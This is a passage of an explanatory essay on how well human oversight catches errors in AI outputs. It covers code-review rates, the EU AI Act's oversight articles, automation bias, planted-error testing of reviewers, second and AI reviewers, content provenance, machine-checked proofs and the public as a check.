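| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, roughly 11 had no human review. The same developers and their new colleagues later produced about 310 changes, of which about 99 had no human review. Changes with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more but didn't keep up with the increase in changes. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

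He and colleagues conclude that code quality did not suddenly drop with the loss of human review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI's code and the automated reviews were good enough that human reviewers would have caught little. But someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it, so the rate of reversals is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people are checking the code. The researchers also caution that their measures miss many defects and problems with maintaining the code later.

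Time pressure affects some people more than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work is heavily automated, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A rule requiring review of every change would be easy for most contributors to follow and hardest for those who submit the most code.

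### The power to act, and the law

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the authority to correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

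Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, apart from some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

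The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 does not cover ordinary chatbots or search summaries, so it does not require anyone to check Google's answers about next year.

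Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. In the experiments at Deusto, people who knew roughly how often the AI was wrong still followed many of its visible errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the developer mainly responsible for awareness, although a reviewer's working conditions also cause automation bias. They add that a court would struggle to decide whether someone had been aware enough.

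Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, has a broader objection to oversight rules. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably.
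3. The promise of oversight still makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the desk and not on the agency or the company that sold the system.

Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that their form of oversight works, then seek public approval before using the algorithm.

Others accept the evidence but draw a less pessimistic conclusion. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that governments should expect overseers to fail and build institutions to check them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an effective overseer needs real influence over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. A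 tired reviewer with a target of 300 cases a day fails at least one of these conditions, but a reviewer in a different job could meet them all.

Human oversight can also be justified on grounds that don't depend on officials spotting errors themselves. Someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit needs a person who can listen and reverse the decision. The complaint identifies the case to examine, so the official doesn't have to find one error among a thousand correct decisions. This justifies a right of appeal, though such a right does little for people who never learn that the decision was wrong.

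Green would also accept oversight that an agency had tested and found to work, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. In practice, though, few rules require anyone to run such a test.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Airports already test their baggage screeners in this way. Many countries require X-ray systems that add an image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener finds it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. An AI product could do the same with false statements in draft reports, as long as it removed them before anyone used the reports.

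Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 test displays, each containing a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared in the test displays. Planting wrong dates might therefore do little to help reviewers spot invented quotations.

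*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reported less encouraging results. It compared planting targets with having two people check each image. In the more realistic experiment, planted targets led people to report more real targets and more false ones, with no convincing gain in d', a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. The study had only about 14 initial observers per condition, so it could have missed a modest gain.

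Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The airport system mostly avoids that loss of trust by telling screeners which threats were tests.

Managers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose a manager plants 50 errors, and the reviewer finds 30 of them (60%) along with 12 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 20, and the reviewer missed 8. If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, this estimate will be too low. A reviewer who catches only 30% of real errors would have found 12 out of 40 and missed 28. So people still have to decide what kinds of error to plant, and they can't plant a kind that nobody has thought of.

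### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they always miss the same ones. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which one searcher tended to miss whatever the other missed, while Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double checking as mixed. At a minimum, the second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the first reviewer's.

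The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also matters. Suppose three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently. If a majority must flag an error, they catch only about 35%, fewer than one reviewer alone. If a single objection is enough, they catch 78% but raise more false alarms. The problem with majorities appeared in part of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where most individuals missed items that appeared 10% of the time and pooling their judgments increased the miss rate.

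A second reviewer can be another AI system. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Different systems evidently miss different errors, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, which someone would have to sort through.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI systems that checked clinical notes. By contrast, the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as they caught false statements. They didn't catch many of either, but their results suggest it would be sensible to have an AI check what a text contains and a person who knows the subject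 look for what is missing.

### Provenance records and fact-checks

For pictures and video, people can check a file's history instead of looking for flaws. Content Credentials, a standard supported by camera makers and software companies, attaches a digitally signed record of how a file was made and edited. If the tool that sharpened the frame from Minneapolis had added such a record, and social media platforms had kept and displayed it, viewers could have learned from it that the picture was altered.

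But screenshots don't keep the record, and many uploads remove it. Most genuine files, including most bystanders' videos, never had one. If people treated a missing record as proof of fakery, liars would have another way to dismiss real evidence. A record also can't show that a caption is true, because a genuine photograph of one riot can illustrate a false story about another. People still have to decide whether they trust whoever signed the record and whether the picture supports the claim.

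Professional fact-checkers can do this checking, as they did with the AI pictures of the Minneapolis shooting and the Paris riots. They have skills and time that ordinary viewers lack, and they publish their reasoning so that others can check it. But they can examine only a small selection of items, usually after many people have seen them, and they don't see the answers chatbots give people in private. They also depend on people to report suspicious material, so they tend to examine errors that somebody has already noticed.

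### Proofs that a machine can check

A few kinds of output allow a much stronger check. In mathematics and software, an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program can verify every step by fixed rules. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of how fluent the proof is, who wrote it or how tired the reviewer feels.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems, so no person could review it line by line. Mathematicians only need to trust the program that checks the proof and confirm that the final statement and its definitions express Fermat's theorem.

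The same method now works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points used for testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that a program started at any of these points will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. This guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system.

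People must still decide whether that guarantee is the one they need, since a payroll program that never crashes can still pay everyone the wrong amount. Someone also has to judge whether the model used in the proof matches the machines that run the software. Bainbridge thought a human monitor might manage this kind of work, judging whether a result is acceptable without retracing each step. But most of what people ask chatbots can't be checked by proof. For example, no proof can show whether a council spokesperson said the words in a quotation, so a reader has to find the original statement.

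### The public as a check

Trained reviewers and the public check AI outputs under very different conditions. An employer can choose reviewers who know the subject, limit their workload, test them with planted errors and let them block an output. A person who asks a chatbot about travel insurance has none of this support, and nobody measures how many errors they miss. Even if they reject an answer, the system can still give it to other people.

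The public's one advantage is its size. If only one reader in 1,000 knows enough to spot a certain error, and 10,000 people see the same picture or search summary, at least one of them will almost certainly spot it. For example, when Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv, any viewer who recognised the street could catch the mistake.

This advantage mostly disappears when a chatbot writes a different answer for each user. An error that appears in one conversation has one reader, and with the same odds, that reader has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The public can help catch errors in material that many people read, but it can't replace reviewers of private advice, however many obvious AI errors people have seen.

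For a shared error to be fixed, someone has to notice it and report it, and a person with access to the system has to act on the report. Google's answer about 2027 was obviously wrong, yet it apparently stayed up for more than a week.
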